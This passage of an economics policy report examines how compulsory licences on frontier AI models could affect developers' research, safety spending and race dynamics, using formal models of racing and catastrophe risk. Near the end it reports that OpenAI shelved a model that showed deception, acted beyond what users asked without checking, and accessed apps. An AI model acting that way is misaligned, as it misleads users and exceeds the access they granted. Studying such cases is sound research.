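This may be partly because patents matter more to some industries than to others. Scherer's *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States* cites research showing that patents played a fairly small role in most large companies' decisions about research spending. A competitor with Xerox's patents still had to design, build and sell copiers. Drugs are different, because a generic manufacturer can cheaply copy a pill once the patent no longer prevents it.

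A compulsory licence on a developer's patents would probably resemble the Xerox case, or have a milder effect, because AI developers rely much more on secrecy than on patents. A licence on weights would be closer to the drug cases, because the licensee would get a finished product. The reassuring results from chemicals and copiers are therefore weak evidence about licences on weights.

### Expectations about the next model

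A compulsory licence affects research by changing what the owner expects to earn from the next invention, since it cannot undo research the owner has already paid for. The German chemical companies could regard the loss of their patents as a consequence of the war, whereas makers of HIV drugs faced threats from one government after another.

Expectations matter especially in AI because a model stays at the frontier for only a few months. A developer whose current model is licensed must decide almost at once how much to spend on its successor. Its calculation might look like this:

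expected margin = margin without a licence − probability of a licence × margin lost to the licence

The hypothetical developer in the royalty example earns a margin of $6 billion a year before development costs of $5 billion. A licence with a 4 per cent royalty reduces that margin by about $1.73 billion, so the developer covers its costs on average as long as the probability of a licence is below about 58 per cent.

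The result also depends on when a licence can begin. If each model sells evenly for a year and a licence can begin only after six months, the developer would lose about $0.86 billion but still cover its costs, even if it were certain to face a licence. For research spending, a guaranteed delay could be worth more to the developer than a higher royalty.

Real developers may have less room than this. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 did not earn back its development costs. A developer in that position invests because it and its investors expect later models to earn much more, and a law that made every future model subject to licensing would reduce that income. An order covering one existing model would do less damage if investors believed it was an exception.

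Investors might not believe a government that promises to limit compulsory licensing. The Xerox order followed dozens of others, so American companies probably learned little from it, but investors would learn a great deal from the first compulsory licence on a frontier model. Dubois warns that governments may be tempted to reduce the rewards they promised once an innovation exists. A government could make its promise more credible by writing narrow grounds and a minimum delay into law before it imposed any licence.

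One reason to doubt that licensing would stop investment altogether is that developers who publish their weights have kept training new models, even though anyone can use the old ones for free. But these companies choose which models to publish and when, and some earn money from related services. A developer whose business depends on selling access to a secret model could not easily adopt their approach.

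### The market and the licensees

A licence should have little effect on a developer's research if it is confined to a country the developer barely serves, as was the case with Bayer's sorafenib in India. Dubois finds that innovation by American drug companies depends especially on revenue in the United States. Baik and colleagues cite a study in which stronger patent protection increased research in wealthy countries but had no effect on drugs for diseases of the poor.

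An AI licence is harder to keep within one country. A licensee with the weights could serve customers elsewhere over the internet, so a licence from a small market could reduce the developer's income in its main markets. Hosted access is easier to confine, because the host can refuse requests from outside the country.

Licensees that do not compete with the developer also threaten its research less. Much of the follow-on innovation after the Bell decree came from companies in industries that Bell was not allowed to enter. The closest equivalent in AI would be a licensee that adapts a model for a use the developer doesn't serve, such as reading old land records in a regional language. The developer would lose few sales and gain a royalty.

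This separation may not last in AI, because frontier models are general-purpose and no decree keeps their developers out of other industries. If a company sells legal software based on a licensed model, the developer could be selling a similar product a year later. Under hosted access, the government could protect most of the developer's income by forbidding licensees to resell general access to the model.

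More competition could also encourage research, as it may have done among the German chemical companies. The effect would probably be weaker for frontier AI, where several developers already compete closely. An additional competitor would put little new pressure on a developer that already has to replace its model every few months, but it would still take some of that developer's income. The case for more competition would be stronger if one developer were far ahead and had begun to slow down.

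### Know-how and new inventions by licensees

American chemical companies needed eight or nine years to get the full benefit of the German patents. A frontier model would be long obsolete by then. But a licensee with the weights could release new products within months.

A licensee with only a frontier model's weights would be poorly placed to research the next model, much like Winthrop, which had Bayer's machines but nobody who knew how to run the whole process.

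The transistor conferences suggest that teaching licensees would help them do more of their own research. It would also hurt the developer more than licensing the weights alone. The German chemical companies could recover partly because their competitors did not know how they worked, and a developer that had to explain its training methods would lose that advantage for both its current and next models. Teaching is easier to justify for safety techniques, where the government wants every company to catch up.

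If cutting Bell's royalty rate from 5 to 2 per cent brought no additional follow-on innovation, a government could choose the higher rate without putting off many licensees, which is more encouraging for developers. But that rate would still fall far short of replacing a frontier developer's lost income. In the royalty example, even a third of licensees' sales, the most they could pay, was far too little. No study of these cases tested a royalty near that high, so it is unclear how many licensees would still invest in new products if they had to pay it.

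## How safety spending responds to lower licence income

A compulsory licence could reduce a developer's safety spending in two ways. It leaves the developer with less money, and it can reduce what the developer earns by making a model safer. The second effect may matter more, because a developer with large reserves can afford safety work at almost any royalty but has little commercial reason to pay for it if most of the benefit goes to licensees.

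Most of the evidence on these effects comes from formal models. The closest is Tsoy's model of how much a developer spends on safety when other companies build products on its AI model.

### A developer and the firms that use its model

In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The AI model lowers each agency's costs but also causes accidents, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. These accidents harm the agency through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the agency and the developer can reduce accidents by collecting more safety examples and training the AI model on them.

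They make their decisions in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much additional safety training to do for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

By the time the bargaining starts, the developer has already paid for its safety work. It can recover the money only if a safer model brings in higher fees.

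A firm's cost per unit sold is:

unit cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of safety examples the developer uses, counted from a baseline of 1 that stands for the model's safety before any extra training. The firm adds k examples of its own. The cost a would remain even with perfect training, while b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. The exponent β determines how quickly those costs fall. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the developer's general examples carry over to the firm's task. If both exponents are 0.5, then 10,000 examples from the developer are worth 100 of the firm's own, and four times as much safety work halves the avoidable accident costs.

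The fee covers the developer's running costs plus a share φ of what the firm gains from the model. This share measures the developer's bargaining power. If φ is 0.5 and better training makes the model worth another $1 million to a firm, the developer can charge that firm $500,000 more.

### Who does the safety work

Each firm has a target for total safety and makes up whatever the developer leaves undone. The target is:

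k_m = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

A measures how much a firm's profit depends on its unit cost, and λ is what the firm pays for each of its own examples.

Theorem 5.2 in Tsoy's paper gives the developer's choice. With m firms, flat access fees and a cost to the developer of λp per example, there are two formulas:

firms also train: n_s = (m × φ × ρ × λ ÷ λp)^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ))

developer does all the training: n_b = (m × φ × ρ × β × b × A ÷ λp)^(1 ÷ (1 + ρβ))

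The developer chooses the smaller of n_s and n_b, and total safety is the larger of n_b^ρ and k_m. (Neither result can fall below 1.)

When customers also train, each example from the developer saves them the cost of collecting their own, so the formula includes λ. When they do no training, the developer's training reduces accidents directly, so the formula includes the accident costs b instead. In both cases the developer trains more when it keeps a larger share of its customers' gain and when it has more customers, since they all benefit from the same training.

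The developer pays for all of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit, so it tends to do too little. If φ and ρ are both 0.5 and the firms also train, the developer uses a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each one bargains alone. By contrast, the firms do more safety work of their own than would maximise their combined profit, because each hopes to take customers from the others.

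### What a royalty cap could do

Tsoy does not consider compulsory licences, so the calculations below apply the formulas to a new case. A cap on royalties can act like a fall in φ. The developer still earns more when its model becomes more valuable to licensees, but keeps a smaller share of the increase.

Suppose that ρ and β are both 0.5, values chosen for convenience rather than estimated, and that a cap halves φ. If the developer does all the safety work, its investment is proportional to φ^0.8 and falls by about 43 per cent. Total safety falls by less, at most 24 per cent, because the developer's additional examples bring diminishing returns. If the firms also train, the developer's investment is proportional to φ² and falls by 75 per cent, but the firms make up the whole difference.

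Three invented markets show how much depends on the firms' own target:

| Firms' target for total safety | Developer's examples | Each firm's own examples | Total safety | Avoidable accident costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 → 5,740 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 76 | up 15% |
| 90 | 10,000 → 3,430 | 0 → 31 | 100 → 90 | up 5% |
| 120 | 10,000 → 2,500 | 20 → 70 | 120 → 120 | no change |

When the target is 90, the firms start to train only after the cap. The developer then cuts its own work more than it would have if they had stayed idle, but total safety falls by only 10 per cent.

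Keeping the total in the bottom row unchanged is expensive because every firm has to repeat work that the developer used to do once for all of them. If φ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the firms together spend about 2.7 times what the developer saves.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than any single percentage, because the percentages depend heavily on the exponents. For any ρ and β between 0 and 1, halving φ reduces the developer's investment by 29 to 50 per cent if the developer does all the work, and by 50 to almost 100 per cent if firms also train.

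Actual royalties could reduce φ by much more than half. In the earlier example of a $10 billion developer, licensees could pay at most $600 million a year, and a 4 per cent royalty came to $72 million, or 12 per cent of that limit. If the developer did not itself serve the licensees' market, a bargain that split the gain evenly would have given it $300 million. If the royalty acted like a fall in φ from 0.5 to 0.12, the developer's investment would drop by about 68 per cent where it does all the safety work, and total safety would drop by up to 44 per cent.

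### Fees that ignore safety

A royalty based on a percentage of sales works differently from a share of the licensees' gain. A travel agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents saves money on fines and complaints, but it pays the same royalty unless its sales change. This royalty therefore removes the main link between safety and the developer's income in Tsoy's model.

Safety work also affects licence income through sales volume, but this link is weaker. Fewer accidents lower the licensees' costs, which lets them cut prices and sell more. If a licensee's unit cost is half the highest price any customer would pay, and safety work reduces the cost by one-hundredth of that price, licensees would sell 2 per cent more under Tsoy's equations. A developer that received $72 million through a fixed charge per unit would then earn another $1.4 million. A developer paid a percentage of sales would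 gain less, because the price falls as the volume rises.

If the volume effect is too small to pay for any safety training, total safety falls to the firms' own target. In the top row of the table, it would fall from 100 to 50, and avoidable accident costs would rise by 41 per cent.

A loss of licence income does not necessarily reduce safety work. Tsoy also considers the case where firms could switch to a competing supplier. The developer then has to charge less, but in this model it does as much safety training as before, because the discount is a fixed amount and each additional dollar of value from safety still raises the fee by the same share φ. A government could in principle design royalties the same way, by deducting a fixed sum from a freely bargained fee instead of capping the developer's share. But it would have to find out what fee the parties would have agreed on, and too large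 a deduction would make the developer stop supplying the model.

If others paid part of the developer's safety costs, that could also offset a cap. In both of Tsoy's formulas, the developer's investment depends on φ ÷ λp, its share of the gain divided by what it pays for each safety example. If φ halves and somebody else pays half the cost, the developer does the same amount of safety work, as long as supplying the model is still profitable. The safety supplement described earlier, under which licensees reimburse 30 per cent of approved spending, would make up for a 30 per cent fall in φ but not for a halving.

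The other measure is a legal minimum for safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum never reduces safety investment, but a very strict one can drive the developer or the firms out of the market. A less strict minimum would be enough to drive out a developer with a capped royalty, because it has less income to pay for the required work.

### More licensees

Compulsory licensing is usually meant to increase the number of companies using a technology, and having more licensees counteracts the effect of a low royalty. Safety training brings in more fees when it serves eight licensees than when it serves two.

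The gain from additional licensees soon levels off because they compete for many of the same customers. The speed at which this happens depends on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.5, with flat fees and the same exponents as before, going from two firms to eight slightly more than offsets a halving of φ if the developer does all the safety work. If there were four firms to begin with, offsetting it would take about 190.

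When licensees do some of the safety work, adding more of them can reduce total safety, because each one sells less and so gains less from reducing its accident costs. Going from two licensees to eight could lower total safety by up to 36 per cent. A government that licensed a model to many small companies might therefore get less safety work from each of them, even if the developer did more.

### What the model leaves out

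Tsoy's developer sells only to other firms, while most frontier developers also sell directly to the public. A developer that keeps most of its customers after a compulsory licence would still do safety work for them, and licensees running the same version of the model would benefit too. The calculations above therefore probably overstate the effect on developers that still have many customers of their own. They are more accurate where licensees have taken over most of the market.

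The calculations may understate the effect if licensees hold the weights. The firms in Tsoy's analysis automatically receive whatever safety training the developer does. A licensee with its own copy of the weights would have to adopt each update, and perhaps pay for it. It might reject an update that made the model refuse more harmless requests or that undid the licensee's own changes. Tsoy finds that when firms use an open-weight model, total safety generally falls to the firms' own target, because they do not benefit from further training by a developer. A compulsory licensee would start from a better position, since the weights would include any safety training done before the transfer. Hosted access avoids most of this problem, because the host can update the model for everyone at once.

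The model also assumes that no firm can use its access to AI to drive the others out of business, and that skipping additional safety training does not have serious consequences. These assumptions fit a travel agency's chatbot better than a frontier AI model that could transform an industry.

Tsoy's analysis covers everyday accidents but not catastrophic risk, which is its most important limit. In that analysis, firms spend on safety because they pay for the accidents. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so profit gives developers and licensees much less reason to prevent one. If developers work to prevent catastrophes mainly out of conviction or because regulators require it, a royalty cap would barely change their commercial incentive to do so, though it could still reduce the money available for that work.

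*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models catastrophic risk directly. A laboratory divides a growing stock of computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51 per cent. With the same approach, a 25 per cent chance falls to 14 per cent.

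Gan assumes the starting probabilities, and the size of the reduction depends on how effective safety research is in the model. The results still suggest that cuts to safety research could do far more damage than an increase in chatbot accidents, and that early cuts might be especially harmful. They do not show how a developer would respond to a lower royalty, because in Gan's model a regulator, rather than a profit-seeking company, divides the computing power.

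A licence on weights could even free some of the computing power allocated in Gan's model. Licensees that run the AI model on their own machines take over customers the developer would otherwise serve. The developer could use the spare capacity for safety research, but a company that has just lost sales to competitors would probably be more tempted to use it for its next model.

### Openness rules and developers' other responses

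A developer facing a new rule can also change its prices or how much it helps companies that build on its AI model. Two models of openness rules include such responses. Neither covers compulsory licences or measures safety, but the rules in them would also make developers share more than they want to.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer, another company that adapts the developer's model for users, and a rival developer that arrives later. The adapting company gets better at using the first developer's model with practice, which gives it a reason to stay. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, but it also makes switching to the rival easier, because the company can reuse published tools and technical details.

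When practice matters a great deal, the first developer charges a low fee at the start to encourage heavy use, because the resulting experience keeps the customer from leaving. If a law then requires full openness, the rival becomes so attractive that the developer can no longer keep the customer. The developer stops trying to secure later income and raises its fee before the customer leaves.

Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when the early harm from the higher fee outweighs the later benefit of cheaper adaptation. They measure harm as a loss of economic welfare (the companies' profits plus the benefit to users), not a loss of safety, and they leave out the safety benefits of openness.

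The trap also seems to need quite specific conditions. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a low fee of 0.5, a high fee of 2.5 and a measure of how much practice helps, which can be at most about 0.267. When this measure is 0.26, their formulas imply that the mandate reduces early adaptation by 42 per cent, raises later adaptation by 4 per cent and lowers welfare by about 3 per cent. But with these fees, the trap appears only when the measure is above about 0.257, which covers less than 4 per cent of its possible range. The trap can disappear if the adapting company's experience is also useful with the rival's model.

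Under a compulsory licence, the government would set the royalty, so the developer could not raise it. The developer could still charge more for its own service, or cut back on work the order did not specify, such as documentation, technical support and later safety training. In Xu and colleagues' model, the developer accepts low income at first because it expects to keep the customer. A developer that expects licensees to leave as soon as they can would have little reason to help them run its AI model safely.

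Xu and colleagues also note that confidential disclosure to a regulator does not necessarily help competitors the way publication does. A government that mainly wants to check a model's safety can therefore avoid some of these responses by requesting access for its own testers instead of ordering a licence.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a rule that developers can choose to break. The regulator sets a threshold θ on a scale from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open), and a developer that falls short pays a penalty p. According to their Proposition 3, the developer stays fully closed if:

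p < θ × (δ + α0 ÷ α1 − ε − c) × α1

Suppose a developer keeps half the revenue from a closed model (δ = 0.5), would gain little reputation from opening it (ε = 0.1) and has low operating costs (c = 0.01). Suppose also that the model's performance barely improves from α0 at release to α1 after another company adapts it. With a threshold of 0.3, the penalty would have to be about 42 per cent of revenue before the developer opened the model.

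A penalty that is too small costs the developer money without making the model more open, which Qiu and colleagues call a deadweight loss. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws the model. Between these extremes, a rule can benefit both the developer and the company adapting the model when the model is weak, because the adapting company's improvements create enough extra revenue to share. When the model is strong, the rule mostly transfers income from the developer to the adapting company. Frontier models are strong by definition, so a compulsory licence would probably transfer income in the same way.

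The deadweight loss could also occur with compulsory licensing. If the fine for refusing a licence were lower than the income the developer would lose by granting one, the developer might pay the fine. It would then have less money for safety work, and nobody would have gained access to the model.

Both models take the quality of the developer's technology as given, so they cannot show whether a developer would invest less in its next AI model or in making that model safe. They can show how it changes its prices or its openness.

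### What is known about safety budgets

No published data appear to show how AI companies' safety spending changes with their revenue or the competition they face. Most available figures describe a single company at one point in time or roughly compare companies.

The most concrete figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is too short to show a trend, and a large training run during that week could have made the share unusually high or low. The estimate also excludes salaries and the cost of running safeguards for customers.

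The 6 per cent figure helps to show whether a licence might reduce safety spending more by tightening the developer's budget or by weakening its return on safety. At 6 per cent of its $5 billion development budget, the hypothetical $10 billion developer would spend $300 million a year on safety. A licence with a 4 per cent royalty left it $730 million short of its development costs, more than it could save by ending all its safety work. If it cut every part of the budget equally, safety would lose about $44 million, or 15 per cent. The calculation based on Tsoy's model gave a 68 per cent cut for the same royalty where the developer did all the safety work. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, but they suggest that the weaker return could do more harm than the tighter budget.

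In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor figures like these. Regular publication would eventually produce the kind of data now missing, at least for one company. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down together, which implies that its allocation depends partly on what competitors do.

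Comparisons between companies rely on weaker measures. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates staff numbers and concludes that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures the share of companies' publications that deal with safety, but expresses doubt that this share indicates much about effort. A company could publish many inexpensive safety papers, or keep its most useful safety work secret.

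The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, not their budgets. Anthropic has the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail. DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of leading models, so they cannot rely on exclusive access to those models for income. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and Xu and colleagues note that in 2026 it released a model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. This would fit the idea that companies do more for safety when they can charge for access. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the companies also differ in size, country and management, so a handful of grades cannot separate the effect of charging for access from these other differences.

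Anthropic has enough cash that a shortage of money probably does not limit its safety spending at present. Mowshowitz points out that the company still does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) also doubt that competition between laboratories is compatible with safety. But money could become a serious constraint if Anthropic lost income for a long time, because it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

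Profit may not fully determine what Anthropic spends on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This status allows the directors to keep funding safety work that does not recover its cost, but does not commit them to any particular amount. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board, though the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

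The export order of June 2026 is limited evidence of how a developer behaves when it suddenly loses income. Anthropic did more safety work, but officials had made better safeguards a practical condition of selling its models again, so the work had an immediate commercial return. A compulsory licence with a fixed royalty would create no such return unless its terms tied the royalty, or the right to keep selling, to the developer's safety work.

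## How forced sharing changes the race between developers

A compulsory licence could give developers less reason to cut corners to win a race, because the loser could still use the winner's model. But it could also shrink the leader's lead and bring in new rivals, which would leave less time for testing. The evidence on which effect is larger comes mostly from formal models, with the rest from one experiment and a few decisions AI companies made in the autumn of 2026.

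### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

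A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can overtake a more capable rival by neglecting safety.

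Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others do. With n teams, the result depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ ÷ (e × n).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c ÷ (e × (n − 1) + 1).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team wins with s = lead ÷ e, where the lead is its advantage over the second team.

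(Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases.)

For two teams with the maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, and a team with low capability rarely wins. When both capabilities are known, even a very capable team takes risks if its rival is nearly as good. At lower enmity, knowing both capabilities can be slightly safer than knowing only one's own, but knowing neither is always safest.

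A licence on weights would give rivals more information, because the licensee could test the model and measure how far it was behind the developer. Developers already learn a lot about each other from released models, so the third case is probably the closest to frontier AI.

### A licence in a race between two teams

The rule for the third case follows from the second team's choice. To overtake a leader with safety s, it would have to accept a safety level below s − lead. If it stays behind, it can expect s × (1 − e) from the leader's AI. It is therefore worth overtaking if:

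s − lead > s × (1 − e)

This is the same as s > lead ÷ e. The leader chooses the highest level of safety that does not tempt its rival to overtake.

A licence lowers enmity by moving some of the winner's reward to the loser. In the terms of this model, enmity is 1 minus the loser's reward divided by the winner's. Suppose the winner would receive 10 and the loser 2, so enmity is 0.8. A licence that moves 3 from the winner to the loser leaves them with 7 and 5, and enmity falls to about 0.29. If the lead was 0.4 before the licence, the outcome depends on how much of it survives:

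| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Licence, lead unchanged | 0.4 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Licence, lead halved | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Licence, lead cut to a quarter | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Licence, no lead left | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 100% |

The licence makes this race safer if the leader keeps more than about 36 per cent of its lead. More generally, a licence makes a race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

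The effect of a licence therefore depends heavily on its timing. A believable promise to license the final, very powerful AI would lower enmity without changing any developer's lead during the race. An order to share today's models would shrink leads at once, but it would have little effect on the final prize unless developers expected such orders to continue.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology to build trust and reduce enmity, but forced sharing may not build much trust. Some enmity also has nothing to do with money. A developer that thinks its rival would be reckless with a powerful AI will still mind losing to it, whatever the licence pays.

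### More competitors

When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With μ = 1 and enmity of 0.8, going from two teams to four raises the chance of disaster from 38 to 69 per cent. If the licence that attracts the two new teams also lowers enmity to 0.29, the chance falls to about 13 per cent.

Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. This is because a weak, risk-taking team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

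In most newer models, extra competitors add to the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.) As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

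*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the model of a single laboratory's computing power to several competing developers. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every developer's profits.

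In Gan's starting scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. If the three instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent. The starting figures are assumptions, so the comparisons are more useful than the percentages.

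A racing developer accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the accumulated hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than r because each developer counts only its own share of the added danger. The second term is the reward for taking the prize from another developer. With three developers, the terms are 0.75 per cent and 7.5 per cent, compared with a threshold of 0.25 per cent under a common rule.

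A compulsory licence would make a head start worth less, which resembles a fall in κ. Halving κ reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, while adding a fourth developer raises it to 81 per cent. If a licence both halved κ and added a fourth developer, the formula implies that the developers would still slow down. A fall in κ of about a quarter would be enough to stop a fourth developer from speeding up the race. This calculation leaves out the additional danger from the fourth developer's own research.

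Many licensees would not count as competitors in any of these race models, because they would not train frontier AI models of their own. But if a licensed model can do AI research, its weights could help a licensee build the next model, even without the developer's know-how.

### Sharing one model or sharing everything

Armstrong and colleagues' model and Gan's seem to give conflicting results for developers that are exactly level. In Armstrong's model, two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions, however small their enmity. In Gan's, if all developers publish their capability findings immediately, they slow to the pace of the common rule.

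Armstrong's teams start from the same position, but each can still gain a private advantage by cutting corners on safety near the end of the race. In Gan's case, no developer can gain such an advantage because every advance reaches all developers at once. Each developer's research also moves the whole industry forward, so the developer has to take into account all of the danger its research adds.

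A compulsory licence on a released model is much closer to the first case, because licensees get one finished model while each developer's current research stays private. Gan points out that the race partly returns if sharing is delayed or if developers keep any research to themselves. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the theoretical model leaves out. To get the full benefit, a government would have to order developers to share their research continuously, which would be far more intrusive than any licence on medicines.

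Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily in the background. The firms risk disaster only when the leader gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If that risk is low, they always race. If it is high enough, the leader can do best by racing a certain distance past the safe level and then pausing until safety research or its rival catches up.

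A licence would end such a pause by letting the rival catch up at once. Once tied, the two firms in this model both pause if they are only a little beyond the safe level, but both race if they are far beyond it. On this reasoning, licensing an AI system that is well ahead of safety research is more dangerous than licensing a modest one.

Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong on the effect of information. They find that the longer firms can hide their progress, the more each has to gain from secretly breaking a mutual pause. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so they can use information only to judge when a risk is worth taking. Firms that interact repeatedly can use it to check that the other is holding back. Repeated interaction describes frontier developers better, since they release several models a year.

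### Protection that grows with the lead

A government could try to limit the damage to leaders by making the royalty depend on how far ahead they are. *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012) examines this in a model of a whole economy, where two firms in each industry try to improve their technology step by step. Under compulsory licensing, a follower can catch up by building on the leader's technology and paying a fee that the government sets.

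When the fee is so high that nobody takes a licence, the economy grows by 2.5 per cent a year. The uniform fee that is best for consumers' welfare cuts growth to 2.1 per cent because leaders expect to keep their advantage for less time. If the fee rises with the lead, growth returns to 2.5 per cent, and a leader five steps ahead receives more than twice as much as one two steps ahead.

Acemoglu and Akcigit call the reason a "trickle-down" effect. In a simplified version where the maximum lead is two steps, research by a firm one step ahead equals:

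constant + η1 − 2 × η2

Here η1 and η2 are the rates at which firms one and two steps ahead lose their protection. A firm one step ahead has more reason to advance if its current protection is weak (a high η1) or if protection at two steps is secure (a low η2).

The graduated fee does not fully restore the leader's incentive to innovate. A firm one step ahead innovates at a rate of 1.1 without licensing, 0.43 with the uniform fee and 0.46 with the graduated fee, so most of the recovery in growth must come from other firms. When the government can also choose the length of patents and the penalties for infringement, the best compulsory licence fee is so high that nobody would pay it.

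A graduated royalty would protect the developers with the most time to spare for safety tests, but it works by encouraging every leader to pull further ahead. Acemoglu and Akcigit treat faster innovation as a benefit, and their model includes no dangerous technologies. In Gan's model, the same encouragement would make the race worse.

Competition law tends to reduce the longest leads most, because a developer far ahead is the most likely target of an order to share. A licence that begins a fixed time after release has the same effect. If licensees receive the weights after 12 months, a developer whose product is 18 months ahead loses about six months of its lead, while one that is six months ahead loses nothing. This weakens the reward for a very long lead but still leaves the leader up to a year for tests, so it may be a better compromise for safety than a graduated royalty.

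### Do developers use a lead for safety?

The argument for protecting leads assumes that a developer with time to spare will spend some of it on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. A lead should reduce that risk, but the leader could also use the extra time to get further ahead.

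Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and earned more right away, but raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

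The experiment did not confirm its main hypotheses. Players facing a 90 per cent maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The estimates imply that a lead did not make players more careful if they had just made an unsafe choice.

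The opponent's behaviour predicted players' choices more reliably. Players were considerably more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had done so in the previous round. A licence might therefore calm the developer that is behind and worry the one that is ahead, but each could be influenced more by how safely the other behaves. The participants were not running AI companies, so this is only modest evidence.

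In the clearest recent case of a delay, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them first.

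OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra more easily than a company with nothing new to sell could have. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. A recent product makes it easier for a company to delay its next release, much as a lead over rivals would. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to cancel, since few businesses want a model that deceives them. We cannot tell whether it would have made the same decision if a competitor had just released a much better model.

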